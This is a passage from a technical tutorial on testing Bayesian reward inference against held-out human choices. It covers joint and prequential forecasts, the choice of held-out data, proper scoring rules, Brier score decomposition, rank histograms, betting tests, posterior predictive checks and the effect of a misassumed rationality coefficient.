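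*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to illustrate the same problem. A program gives a group of scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the program unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear. A second held-out choice from the same person provides the same kind of information as the second doctor's label.

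### What joint forecasts add

A joint forecast gives probabilities for several choices together. Let K be the number of times the person chooses A in m further choices of the same kind. If p were known, K would have a binomial distribution with mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). Since p is uncertain, the variance of K is the average of that binomial variance plus the variance of its mean:

Var(K) = E[mp(1 − p)] + Var(mp)

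The average of p(1 − p) is p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p), and Var(mp) is m²Var(p). Substituting these gives

Var(K) = m·p̄(1 − p̄) + m(m − 1)·Var(p)

For a single choice, m − 1 is zero, so the spread of the posterior does not affect the variance. For larger m, the spread's contribution grows roughly with m², while that of the ordinary randomness of choice grows only with m. In the example, Var(p) is 0.0207. With 20 further choices, the variance is 4.0 + 7.8 = 11.9, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4. The falsely certain observer leaves out the second term and gets a variance of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0.

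| Forecast | Correct posterior | Certain that θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice is A | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Next two choices are the same | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of K in 20 choices | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| A chosen 10 times or fewer in 20 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

To compute a joint forecast from samples, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the choices within each sampled reward function, then averages the products over the samples. Averaging before multiplying treats the choices as independent and reintroduces false certainty.

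Pairs of choices reveal the variance of p but not the rest of its distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k responses per case give good estimates of the first k moments, so a third choice would add information about whether the distribution is lopsided. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) analyse the joint log score as the number of held-out outcomes grows without limit. They prove that, under some technical conditions, its expected shortfall from perfect inference converges to the divergence between the correct posterior and the one the forecaster used. Their posterior is over the rule that produces outcomes, which here means the choice probabilities, so reward functions that predict the same choices remain indistinguishable.

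Wen and colleagues also show why joint forecasts matter for decisions. A system recommends two films out of four to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user. The other two each have a 50% chance, but one is almost certain to please the first type of user and the other is almost certain to please the second. Recommending these two nearly guarantees that the user will like at least one film. A system that picked the films with the highest individual chances would recommend the first two instead, leaving either type of user with more than a 10% chance of liking neither.

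Approximate posteriors that perform similarly on single forecasts can perform very differently on joint ones. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural-network forecaster on simulated two-way classification problems. On single forecasts, their errors ranged from 0.122 to 0.130 and their calibration errors from 0.078 to 0.085. On joint forecasts of ten outcomes, the errors ranged from 0.95 for a slow sampling method to 1.38 for a variational one. The variational method did slightly worse than an ordinary network that doesn't represent its own uncertainty. Success in a later task, which involved choosing actions and learning from the results, correlated highly with joint accuracy but not significantly with single-forecast accuracy. These were not reward-inference methods, but Bayesian reward inference relies on the same kinds of approximation.

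### Why the test needs many people

Each person gives only one value of K. If someone chooses A 10 times out of 20, that result is unsurprising under the correct posterior and fairly surprising under the falsely certain one, but it rules out neither. More choices from the same person don't solve this, because they all come from the same θ.

The number of people required depends on how many held-out choices each one makes. Suppose each person has chosen A three times out of four, the correct posterior describes them, and the researcher wants the excess variance over the falsely certain forecast to be about twice its standard error. About 15 people are enough if each makes 20 held-out choices, but about 700 are needed if each makes only two. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect, so if an observer's posterior has half the correct variance of p, the 20-choice design needs nearly 60 people.

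Real people will have different records and so different forecasts. The researcher can still pool their results by dividing each person's deviation (K minus its forecast mean) by the forecast standard deviation. The squares of these ratios should average 1. In the example, they would average about 3 for the falsely certain observer.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study the general version of this test for binary outcomes (0 or 1) in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*. A forecaster states a mean and a variance for the unknown probability p, and the researcher observes two independent outcomes per case. The researcher tests the mean with the first outcome and the variance with the product of both, because that product equals 1 with probability p². Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the stated values to make the problem tractable. The error of their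 calibration estimate then falls roughly as 1/√n in the number of cases n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. They prove that no method can improve on this rate.

All of this assumes that a person's choices are independent once p is fixed. If people differ in how carefully they choose, or an assumed noise level is wrong for someone, the resulting errors repeat across that person's choices and also inflate the variance of K. Excess variance therefore shows that the forecasts are too narrow, but not necessarily because they leave out uncertainty about the reward.

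### Forecasting one choice at a time

Joint probabilities are hard to inspect when there are many choices. An equivalent method is to forecast one choice, observe it, update the posterior, and forecast the next. Philip Dawid developed this into a general approach to statistics in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he recalls that it grew out of his 1982 paper on calibration, "The well-calibrated Bayesian".

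The equivalence follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(y₁, …, yₘ|D) = P(y₁|D) × P(y₂|D, y₁) × … × P(yₘ|D, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₘ are the held-out choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log score of the joint forecast equals the total log score of the updated single forecasts. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses the same identity to show that the model with the smallest cumulative log loss is also the one that gives the data the highest marginal likelihood.

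In the example, both observers begin with a forecast of 0.72. If the person chooses A, the correct posterior shifts towards larger θ and the next forecast rises to 0.75. If the person chooses B, the next forecast falls to 0.65. The falsely certain observer forecasts 0.72 every time, because no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. False certainty can therefore be detected as a failure to learn from the held-out choices. If the observer never updates, the total contains only repeated single forecasts and again does not reveal the posterior's spread.

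The size of the update reveals the variance directly. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, compare it to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know. In the notation used here, their formula is

Var(p) = P(A) × [P(A after seeing A) − P(A)]

This gives 0.722 × (0.751 − 0.722), or about 0.021, as before. Calibrated forecasts of pairs are provably equivalent to a calibrated mean and variance, or to a calibrated table of covariances when there are more than two possible responses. In a simulation, a Bayesian classifier with a wrong prior became confident in a wrong answer after being fitted to a large data set with one response per input, while a model trained on pairs of responses gave uncertainty estimates that matched its real error.

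The researcher can update the posterior after each choice without running the inference again. To do this, they multiply the weight of each sampled reward function by the probability of that choice under that function, then rescale the weights to sum to one. Once nearly all the weight falls on a few samples, the researcher needs to draw new ones.

Dawid also proposed that a test should use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. *Prequential probability* (2009) explains that the strategy the forecaster used, or would have used had events gone differently, is irrelevant. Such a test can therefore compare a Bayesian reward model with a program that copies past behaviour without inferring a reward, but a good result is evidence only about the forecasts.

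A good score at each step doesn't guarantee realistic sequences either. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted models of strategic choice to 67 people and several language models playing a 150-round game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk. They scored each model on held-out choices, then had the best one simulate whole games from its own earlier choices. For people, the simulated players worked in 35% of rounds and the real ones in 34%. For the language model DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt, the best-scoring model simulated work in 66% of rounds, when the real figure was 1.4%. A single-step forecast starts from the real history, which can keep even a poor model's predictions close to the real choices. The best-scoring model is also only the best of the candidates, all of which may be poor.

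### Choosing related choices

Testing joint forecasts adds little to testing single ones if the held-out choices are unrelated. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, give the example of a large bag of coins with different unknown biases. A few tosses of randomly drawn coins can't show whether a forecaster would learn from repeated tosses of the same coin, because hardly any coin is tossed twice.

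They found the same problem in logistic regression, which has the same form as the Boltzmann model of a choice between two options when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With five or more features, even joint forecasts of 10,000 randomly chosen cases did not produce a factor-of-two difference between the best possible forecaster and one that always predicted 50%. They instead picked two cases at random and drew ten test cases from those two, with repeats, which separated the forecasters clearly. Repeating one case wasn't enough, because a forecaster that wrongly assumes every case has the same answer would also do well.

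For reward inference, this suggests asking each person several questions whose answers depend on the same few features. People asked exactly the same question again may remember their last answer and repeat it. Varying the surface details while keeping the trade-off the same should reduce this problem.

### What to hold out

The choice of held-out data determines what the test measures. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) illustrates this with students nested in classes, schools and regions. "Predicting a student's grade" could mean predicting it for a new student in a known class or for a new student in an unknown region, and the paper recommends deciding which is meant before any evaluation.

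The easiest design is to hide choices at random. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into five parts and forecasts each part from the other four. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) evaluates forecasts of actions this way and reports calibration errors of 0.23 and 0.24 for two Bayesian methods of inferring rewards. Random splitting tests whether a method can fill gaps in behaviour it has mostly seen. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* describes this as closer to interpolation than prediction.

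This design is also the most exposed to leakage, where the visible data reveal the hidden choices by a route other than the reward. Suppose someone with θ = 0 picks A or B at random each Monday and repeats that choice through Friday. The researcher hides Wednesday, and the other four days are all A. An observer with the earlier uniform prior, who treats these as four independent choices, forecasts A for Wednesday with probability 0.81. The person always chooses A on Wednesday when the other four days are A, so the forecasts look underconfident. For the following Monday the same posterior again gives 0.81, but the person chooses A only half the time, which shows that the reward posterior is actually overconfident.

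Holding out later choices prevents this leak if the gap is long enough for the habit to lapse. The forecaster then uses only past choices, as in the prequential approach. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* identifies this as a main difference from ordinary cross-validation, which also uses later data to predict earlier data. Later choices test whether the inferred reward stays useful over time. A failure may mean that the person has learned, become tired or changed their mind, rather than that the posterior was wrong when the observer formed it.

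Hiding whole tasks keeps every choice from one task on the same side of the split. Neighbouring steps in a task often serve one plan, so someone who sees steps 4 and 6 of a drive can guess step 5 without knowing why the driver is going that way. Bajgar and colleagues avoided this in their control experiments by testing on 100 separate trajectories, though these came from the same kind of simulated expert in the same environment. If the hidden tasks differ in kind from the visible ones, the test also shows whether someone's values in one activity predict their choices in another.

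Hiding all of a person's choices tests the prior over rewards, including how much people vary, rather than the posterior that an observer would form after watching that person. This is because, in a model where each person's reward parameters are drawn from a population, other people's data are informative about a new person only through the population distribution. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) makes this point with patients in a medical study. To test the posterior, the researcher can leave the person out while fitting the population model, then reveal a few of their choices and forecast the rest. People who share a household or copied each other's answers should be on the same side of the split.

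Holding out whole people reduces the effective sample size. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) notes that scoring all of a group's observations jointly yields only one log score per group. A study with 30 people and 200 choices each therefore has 30 scores rather than 6,000.

Holding out whole environments means inferring the reward in one setting and forecasting choices in another, where the available actions or their consequences differ. After a road closes, a driver's usual turns no longer predict their route well, but a reward function that describes how they value time, tolls and scenery can still be used to forecast one. This design removes the advantage of copying past behaviour and can distinguish reward functions that predicted the same choices in the original setting. It requires more assumptions, because the researcher has to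 know what the person believes about the new environment. A driver who hasn't heard that their usual road is closed will still drive towards it, whichever detour their reward function favours.

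## Scoring the forecasts

After collecting the held-out choices, the researcher has a list of forecast probabilities, each paired with what the person did. Meteorologists developed most of the methods for judging such lists, because they issue probability forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained. As a small example, suppose an observer has inferred people's rewards and forecasts 200 held-out choices between two options, each time giving the probability of the option that the inferred rewards favour. For now, assume each choice comes from a different person.

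| Forecast for the favoured option | Choices | Times people chose it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast. The points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Both points here lie below it, because people chose the favoured option less often than the observer predicted. When the forecasts take many different values, the researcher groups similar ones into bins and plots one point per bin.

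*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave a chance of rain of 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier added that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses each probability. A reliability diagram should therefore show the number of forecasts in each bin.

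Expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total number of forecasts, fₖ is the forecast in bin k and oₖ is the observed frequency in that bin. For the 200 choices, the formula gives ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.10.

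Of the two gaps, only the one in the 0.9 bin is evidence of miscalibration. If the favoured option had a 0.6 probability of being chosen, its frequency in 100 choices would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, so a gap of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. At 0.9 the standard error is 0.03, and the gap of 0.15 is five times that. Assuming too high a value of β would produce this kind of error.

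### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened, and the researcher averages the grades. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome y, which is 1 if the person chose the favoured option and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − y)²

Lower scores are better, and the observer scores 0.23. Brier's original formula adds the errors for both outcomes, so it would give 0.46. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", or reporting something other than what they believed.

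The score achieves this. Suppose someone believes that the favoured option has probability q but reports f. Their expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The first term is zero when f = q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only optimal strategy.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports f, the expected log score is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Its slope in f is zero only at f = q, where it reaches its maximum.

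Some natural alternatives are not strictly proper. One is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Under this score, someone who believes an outcome has probability 0.6 expects 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 1. Accuracy, the share of choices where the person took the option rated more likely, is proper but not strictly so. The observer's accuracy is 65%, and it would still be 65% if every forecast had given 0.99 to the option rated more likely.

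The Brier and log scores can rank two forecasters differently. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. If the observer had said 0.99 instead of 0.9, the Brier score would have risen from 0.230 to 0.248, still slightly better than that forecaster's, but the log score would have fallen from −0.674 to −0.926, which is much worse. If someone makes a choice that the observer gave zero probability, the log score is minus infinity. This heavy penalty for confident errors suits systems that act on near-certainties, but it also lets a few slips by the people under study dominate the average.

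Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases. If a person chooses almost at random, even a forecaster who understands them well will get a Brier score of about 0.25 or worse. Skill scores adjust for this by dividing the improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest possible improvement, but they are generally improper.

### Splitting the Brier score

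If the observer's forecasts had been the true probabilities, the Brier score would have averaged 0.165. To find out what went wrong, the researcher can split the actual score into three parts, as Allan Murphy did in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Writing ō for the overall frequency, 130/200 = 0.65, the parts are:

- Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. This depends only on the choices.
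- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² = ½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.10² = 0.01. This is larger when the forecasts separate choices with different frequencies.
- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − fₖ)² = ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.15² = 0.0125. Despite the name, a large value is bad.

Together they give 0.2275 − 0.01 + 0.0125 = 0.23.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert obtains the same parts by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. The observer's own forecasts score 0.23. Replacing each forecast with the frequency in its bin, 0.55 or 0.75, gives 0.2175, and forecasting 0.65 every time gives 0.2275. Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. The method also works for other scores. For the log score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability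 is 0.647 − 0.022 + 0.049 = 0.674.

The constant forecast of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated on these data and scores better than the observer. The observer's forecasts do contain information that the constant lacks, because people chose the favoured option 75% of the time in one bin and 55% in the other, a difference of about three standard errors. But overconfidence worsens the observer's score by more than this information improves it. The constant was chosen with hindsight, since nobody knew the overall frequency in advance, but any constant from 0.60 to 0.70 would have scored at least as well as the observer. The scores of the observer and the 0.65 constant differ by 0.0025, with a standard error of about 0.011, so the data don't show which would do better on new choices.

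Zhu and Ebert point out that a forecaster can always correct reliability statistically afterwards, but can't improve resolution this way. If only the forecasts matter, poor resolution is therefore the more serious failing in an observer of human choices. But when the aim is to test a reward posterior, correcting the forecasts hides evidence of a fault in the posterior without fixing it.

The overall frequency is often too easy to beat as a reference forecast. Siegert evaluated forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. The forecasts' apparent gain over the reference fell by almost half when the reference was based on the previous summer instead of the long-run average. For human choices, a comparable reference would be the forecast that people repeat what they did last time, which needs no theory of what they want.

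### Rank histograms and sharpness

The scores above treat choices one at a time, so they can't reveal the spread of the posterior. To assess the spread, the researcher can use a rank histogram of K, the number of times a person chooses A in a series of held-out choices. The method resembles simulation-based calibration, but it works on real people because it ranks an observable count instead of the true reward. For each person, the researcher simulates the series under, for example, 99 reward functions drawn from the posterior and finds where the real count ranks among the simulated ones, breaking ties at random.

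As before, correct forecasts give a flat histogram and forecasts that are too narrow give a U shape. In the running example with 20 further choices, the correct posterior gives a 16% chance of 10 or fewer As and a 21% chance of 18 or more. The observer who is certain that θ = 0.95 puts these chances at 3% and 5%, so too many people fall at the ends of that observer's histogram.

As with simulation-based calibration, a flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with four forecasters and 10,000 outcomes, simulated from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that changed each time. The first, ideal forecaster knew the mean. The second ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution. The third mixed the right distribution with one shifted up or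 down at random. The fourth passed each task to one of three assistants, whose forecasts were respectively too high, too low and too wide.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Log score, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Mixes in a shifted distribution | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
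| Three biased assistants | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

All four histograms looked flat, although every forecast from the assistants was wrong. The widths and the log scores picked out the ideal forecaster.

Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness means narrowness for a distribution and, for the probability of a choice, how far the forecasts move from the overall average towards 0 or 1. The constant forecast of 0.65 is calibrated but has no sharpness. The observer's forecasts lie 0.15 either side of their average, while the actual frequencies lie only 0.10 either side of theirs, so the forecasts are sharper than the evidence justifies. In *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2014), Gneiting and Katzfuss add that the principle is relative to the information available. An observer who has seen four choices shouldn't make forecasts as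 sharp as those of an observer who has seen 400.

The principle is not enough to rank forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasts that pass the histogram test with a smaller total variance than the ideal forecaster's. A strictly proper score protects against ranking such forecasts above the ideal one, because no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

### Small samples and many bins

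Expected calibration error can't be negative, so chance variation pushes it upwards. A perfectly calibrated observer who made these 200 forecasts would average about 0.03. If the forecasts varied slightly around 0.6 and 0.9 and the researcher sorted them into 20 bins of ten, the average would be about 0.095, almost as high as the actual observer's 0.10. The error therefore means little without the number of bins and choices.

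The parts of the Brier score have the same problem. If every forecast has its own bin, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, and correcting the forecasts appears to make them perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows more generally that the split overstates what recalibration could achieve. Bins that are too wide cause the opposite problem, because overconfident and underconfident forecasts in one bin can cancel out. When forecasts vary within a bin, the three parts also do not add up exactly to the Brier score, unless the researcher computes them as differences between scores, as Siegert does.

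One remedy is to simulate the choices many times from the observer's own forecasts and compute the calibration error each time with the same bins. This shows how large an error to expect from chance alone.

### Several choices from the same person

Suppose that the 100 choices forecast at 0.9 came from five people making 20 choices each. If one person rejected the favoured option 12 times and another rejected it 13 times, those two would account for all 25 failures. The result might then show only that the observer misjudged two people, which will sometimes happen even when the posterior is correct.

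If two choices by one person have correlation ρ, then m choices from each person multiply the variance of the observed frequency by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the running example, uncertainty about θ alone gives ρ = 0.0207/0.2007, or about 0.10. With m = 20, this raises the standard error in the 0.9 bin from 0.030 to 0.052, so the gap is three standard errors instead of five. With ρ = 0.3, the gap is less than two standard errors. Five people are too few to estimate ρ well. The usual solution is to treat the person as the unit, for instance by resampling whole people when computing standard errors.

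Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain when a Bayesian should expect to be calibrated. Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect it. Without that feedback, forecasters who regard the events as interchangeable should expect it only if they also regard them as independent. An observer who forecasts 20 choices from a fixed posterior has no feedback and doesn't regard the choices as independent, because all 20 depend on the same uncertain reward. Updating after each choice removes this source of correlation if the model is right.

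### Errors that cancel

In the 0.6 bin, people took the favoured option in 55 of 100 choices, which looked acceptable. Suppose 50 of those choices were on weekdays, when people took the favoured option 40 times, and 50 were at weekends, when they took it 15 times. The frequencies are then 0.80 and 0.30, both much further from 0.6 than chance would plausibly explain, but the two errors nearly cancel in the total.

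Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a Bayesian who receives feedback must expect to be calibrated on any subset of occasions, as long as the rule for picking them uses only information available before each outcome. A researcher can therefore test calibration on many such subsets as well as over all occasions. Dawid's example is a forecaster who wrongly treats a series of events as independent. The forecasts settle at the overall frequency, so they are calibrated over all occasions but not on those that follow a success. Similarly, a person with a habit might choose A half the time overall but repeat the previous choice 80% of the time. A constant forecast of 0.5 for A is calibrated over all occasions, but it is far too low after each A, when the actual frequency is 0.8.

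The subsets must not depend on the outcomes, because a researcher could make any forecaster look badly calibrated by picking out the choices that went against its forecasts. Even when the subsets meet this condition, a perfectly calibrated observer has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent subset tests at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore list the subsets in advance and correct for the number of tests.

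### More than two options

With three or more options, calibration has a weak and a strong version. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines weak calibration for each option separately. For example, an option should occur 30% of the time when its forecast is 30%. Strong calibration requires every option to occur as often as predicted across all the cases where the forecaster gives the same full set of probabilities.

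Their weather example also applies to a driver choosing between a motorway, a main road and a scenic route. The observer forecasts probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for these routes on some days and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) on others. If the two kinds of day are equally common, and the driver takes the main road on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the 30% forecasts for the main road look right on average even though neither full forecast is correct.

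Testing the strong version takes far more data. If the observer rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for two options, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Rankings are harder still, because the number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of options. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on parts of a ranking, such as pairs of options, doesn't guarantee calibration on the whole. The Brier and log scores need no bins and are strictly proper for any number of options, so they are the safer summary when data are limited.

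### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often look at the results before data collection is finished, and stop if the forecasts are clearly failing. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after every 20 choices, a perfectly calibrated observer will fail at least one of the ten tests in a 200-choice experiment about 19% of the time, and is certain to fail eventually if the testing continues indefinitely.

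A betting test avoids the problem. Gneiting and colleagues describe work by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, a sceptic and nature. Suppose the sceptic starts with one unit of money and names a rival forecast g before each choice. After the choice, the sceptic's money changes by a factor equal to the rival's probability for what happened divided by the observer's. If the observer's f is correct, the expected factor is

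f × (g/f) + (1 − f) × (1 − g)/(1 − f) = 1

The sceptic therefore can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the total. Rejecting the forecasts when the total reaches 20 units is a valid test at the 5% level.

Against the forecasts of 0.9, a sceptic who always bets on 0.8 loses 11% of the money each time someone chooses the favoured option and doubles it each time someone doesn't. After 75 choices of the favoured option and 25 of the other, the sceptic has turned one unit into about 4,900. Against the forecasts of 0.6, a sceptic who bets on 0.5 ends with 1.01 units. These results match those from the standard errors for both bins. The logarithm of the money equals the sceptic's total log score minus the observer's, so the test compares log scores and also provides a significance level.

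The forecasts must account for everything that has happened so far. When the same person makes several choices, the observer has to update after each one, or a correct posterior may fail the test.

### Posterior predictive checks

Posterior predictive checks compare choices simulated from the posterior with the real choices. They can examine any feature of behaviour, such as how often someone switches between options. The p-value is the share of simulated records in which that feature is at least as extreme as in the real record.

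The check favours the model when it uses the same choices that produced the posterior. Suppose someone chooses A 14 times in a row and then B six times. An observer treats the choices as independent, with a uniform prior on the probability of A. After seeing all 20 choices, the observer simulates new records of the same length. These contain 13.6 As on average, so the real 14 looks normal. If the person had chosen A only three times, the simulated average would have been 3.6. Because the posterior is fitted to the same data, the number of As will rarely look surprising.

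Other features can still reveal the problem, such as the number of switches between options. The real record has one switch, while the simulated records average about eight, and fewer than 1% of them have as few as one. Reusing the data does the least harm when the model was not free to fit the feature being checked.

Holding out some of the choices restores the power of the first check. Suppose the observer infers the probability from the first ten choices, all As, and forecasts the last ten. Under that forecast, the chance of four or fewer As is 0.4%, and the person chose A four times. This feature looked normal in the earlier check but is now strong evidence against the model.

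Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list two other remedies in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. A researcher can remove the information in the chosen feature from the posterior before running the check, or simulate the entire procedure to learn which p-values a correct model would produce. The second remedy is slow because, like simulation-based calibration, it repeats the inference for every artificial data set.

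Liu and colleagues propose comparing the posterior with a second distribution over the model's parameters, chosen for how well its averaged forecasts fit the data. As data accumulate, both distributions should narrow to the same answer if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the second can stay spread out while the posterior typically still narrows. They tested the comparison on simulated data and seismic imaging, not on rewards. It looks well suited to a person who pursues different goals on different days, because a mixture of reward functions would describe that person's choices better than any single one.

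### Passing without knowledge

Dawid's theorem implies that Bayesians who receive feedback must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. Oakes (1985) showed that no prior can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes. The reward posterior therefore can't be used to detect miscalibration in its own model, so an outside test is needed.

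Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that choosing forecasts partly at random lets a forecaster get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what produces them. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that this works even when the events are an opponent's moves. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a countable list of calibration tests in advance can pass them all, so testing more subsets doesn't, in principle, expose a forecaster who knows nothing about the events.

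A program could pass a long calibration test on someone's choices without representing what the person wants. A Bayesian reward model isn't normally designed to game the test, but a developer may adjust its forecasts until they pass, and the result is then weak evidence about the posterior.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give a simple adjustment that replaces each forecast with the average outcome on previous occasions when the forecaster gave that number. They prove that, in the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the reliability term. In a long series like the one in the example, it would change 0.9 to about 0.75, but the inferred rewards would be just as overconfident as before.

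Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. If a person alternates between A and B, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who predicts every choice correctly are both calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. A forecaster with no information about the events can drive the calibration error to zero, but generally not the Brier score. A reward model should therefore have to achieve a better Brier score than two baselines on the same choices: always forecasting the overall frequency, and a program that copies past behaviour.

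The researcher can also withhold the outcomes until the observer has submitted every forecast. The procedures that guarantee calibration then fail, because they need to learn from each outcome. However, this also brings back the correlation between one person's choices, and a constant forecast based on earlier data may still pass the test.

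## How the assumed noise level affects the test

In the 200-choice example, people chose the options with a forecast probability of 0.9 only 75% of the time, as they would if the observer had assumed too high a rationality coefficient, β. But a wrong β can also distort only the inferred reward or only the forecasts, depending largely on whether anything fixes the scale of the reward.

### When the scale of the reward is free

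In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of action a against action b (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are

ln[P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)]

Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every Q-value by the same constant, so choices depend only on β times the reward. Suppose someone picks A over B 75% of the time in a long series of choices, where A has one more unit than B of a feature worth θ per unit. The log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10. An observer who assumes β = 1 will estimate θ at 1.10, and one who assumes β = 2 will estimate it at 0.55.

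If the prior is flat, doubling β halves every value in the posterior. The estimates and their intervals both shrink by half, so the relative uncertainty is unchanged. With several features, the ratios between their values, such as how much extra driving time a person would accept for a scenic route, are also unchanged. An observer who assumes β and one who assumes 2β therefore make the same forecasts, and no test on held-out choices can show which is right. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change the best policy.

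### When something fixes the scale

Measuring rewards in money can fix their scale. If the unit is the euro, a one-euro toll reduces the driver's reward by one unit, and an observer who assumes too high a β will expect drivers to avoid expensive roads more reliably than they do. Normalising the reward also fixes the scale, as Brown and Niekum did by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and so does a prior that allows only a limited range of values.

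The prior in the running example is of this last kind, because θ can only be 0, 1 or 2. After three choices of A and one of B, the posterior depends on the assumed β as follows:

| Assumed β | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.21 | under 0.01 |

With β = 4, someone who valued the feature at all would choose B less than 2% of the time. The single choice of B therefore outweighs the three choices of A, and the observer is fairly sure that the person doesn't care about the feature.

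Collecting more choices doesn't remove the error. Suppose the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2. Someone with θ = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, which is exactly what the observer expects from someone with θ = 1. The forecasts will be perfect, but the posterior will settle on half the true value. Someone with θ = 1 chooses A 73% of the time. The observer's candidates predict 50%, 88% and 98%, and θ = 1, which predicts 88%, fits best in the long run. The posterior will then settle on the correct reward, but the forecasts will be much too confident.

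### The calibration slope

Suppose the observer has the right reward function but the wrong β. The true log-odds of a choice are β_true times the difference in Q-values, and the forecast log-odds are β_assumed times the same difference. Dividing one by the other gives

true log-odds = (β_true / β_assumed) × forecast log-odds

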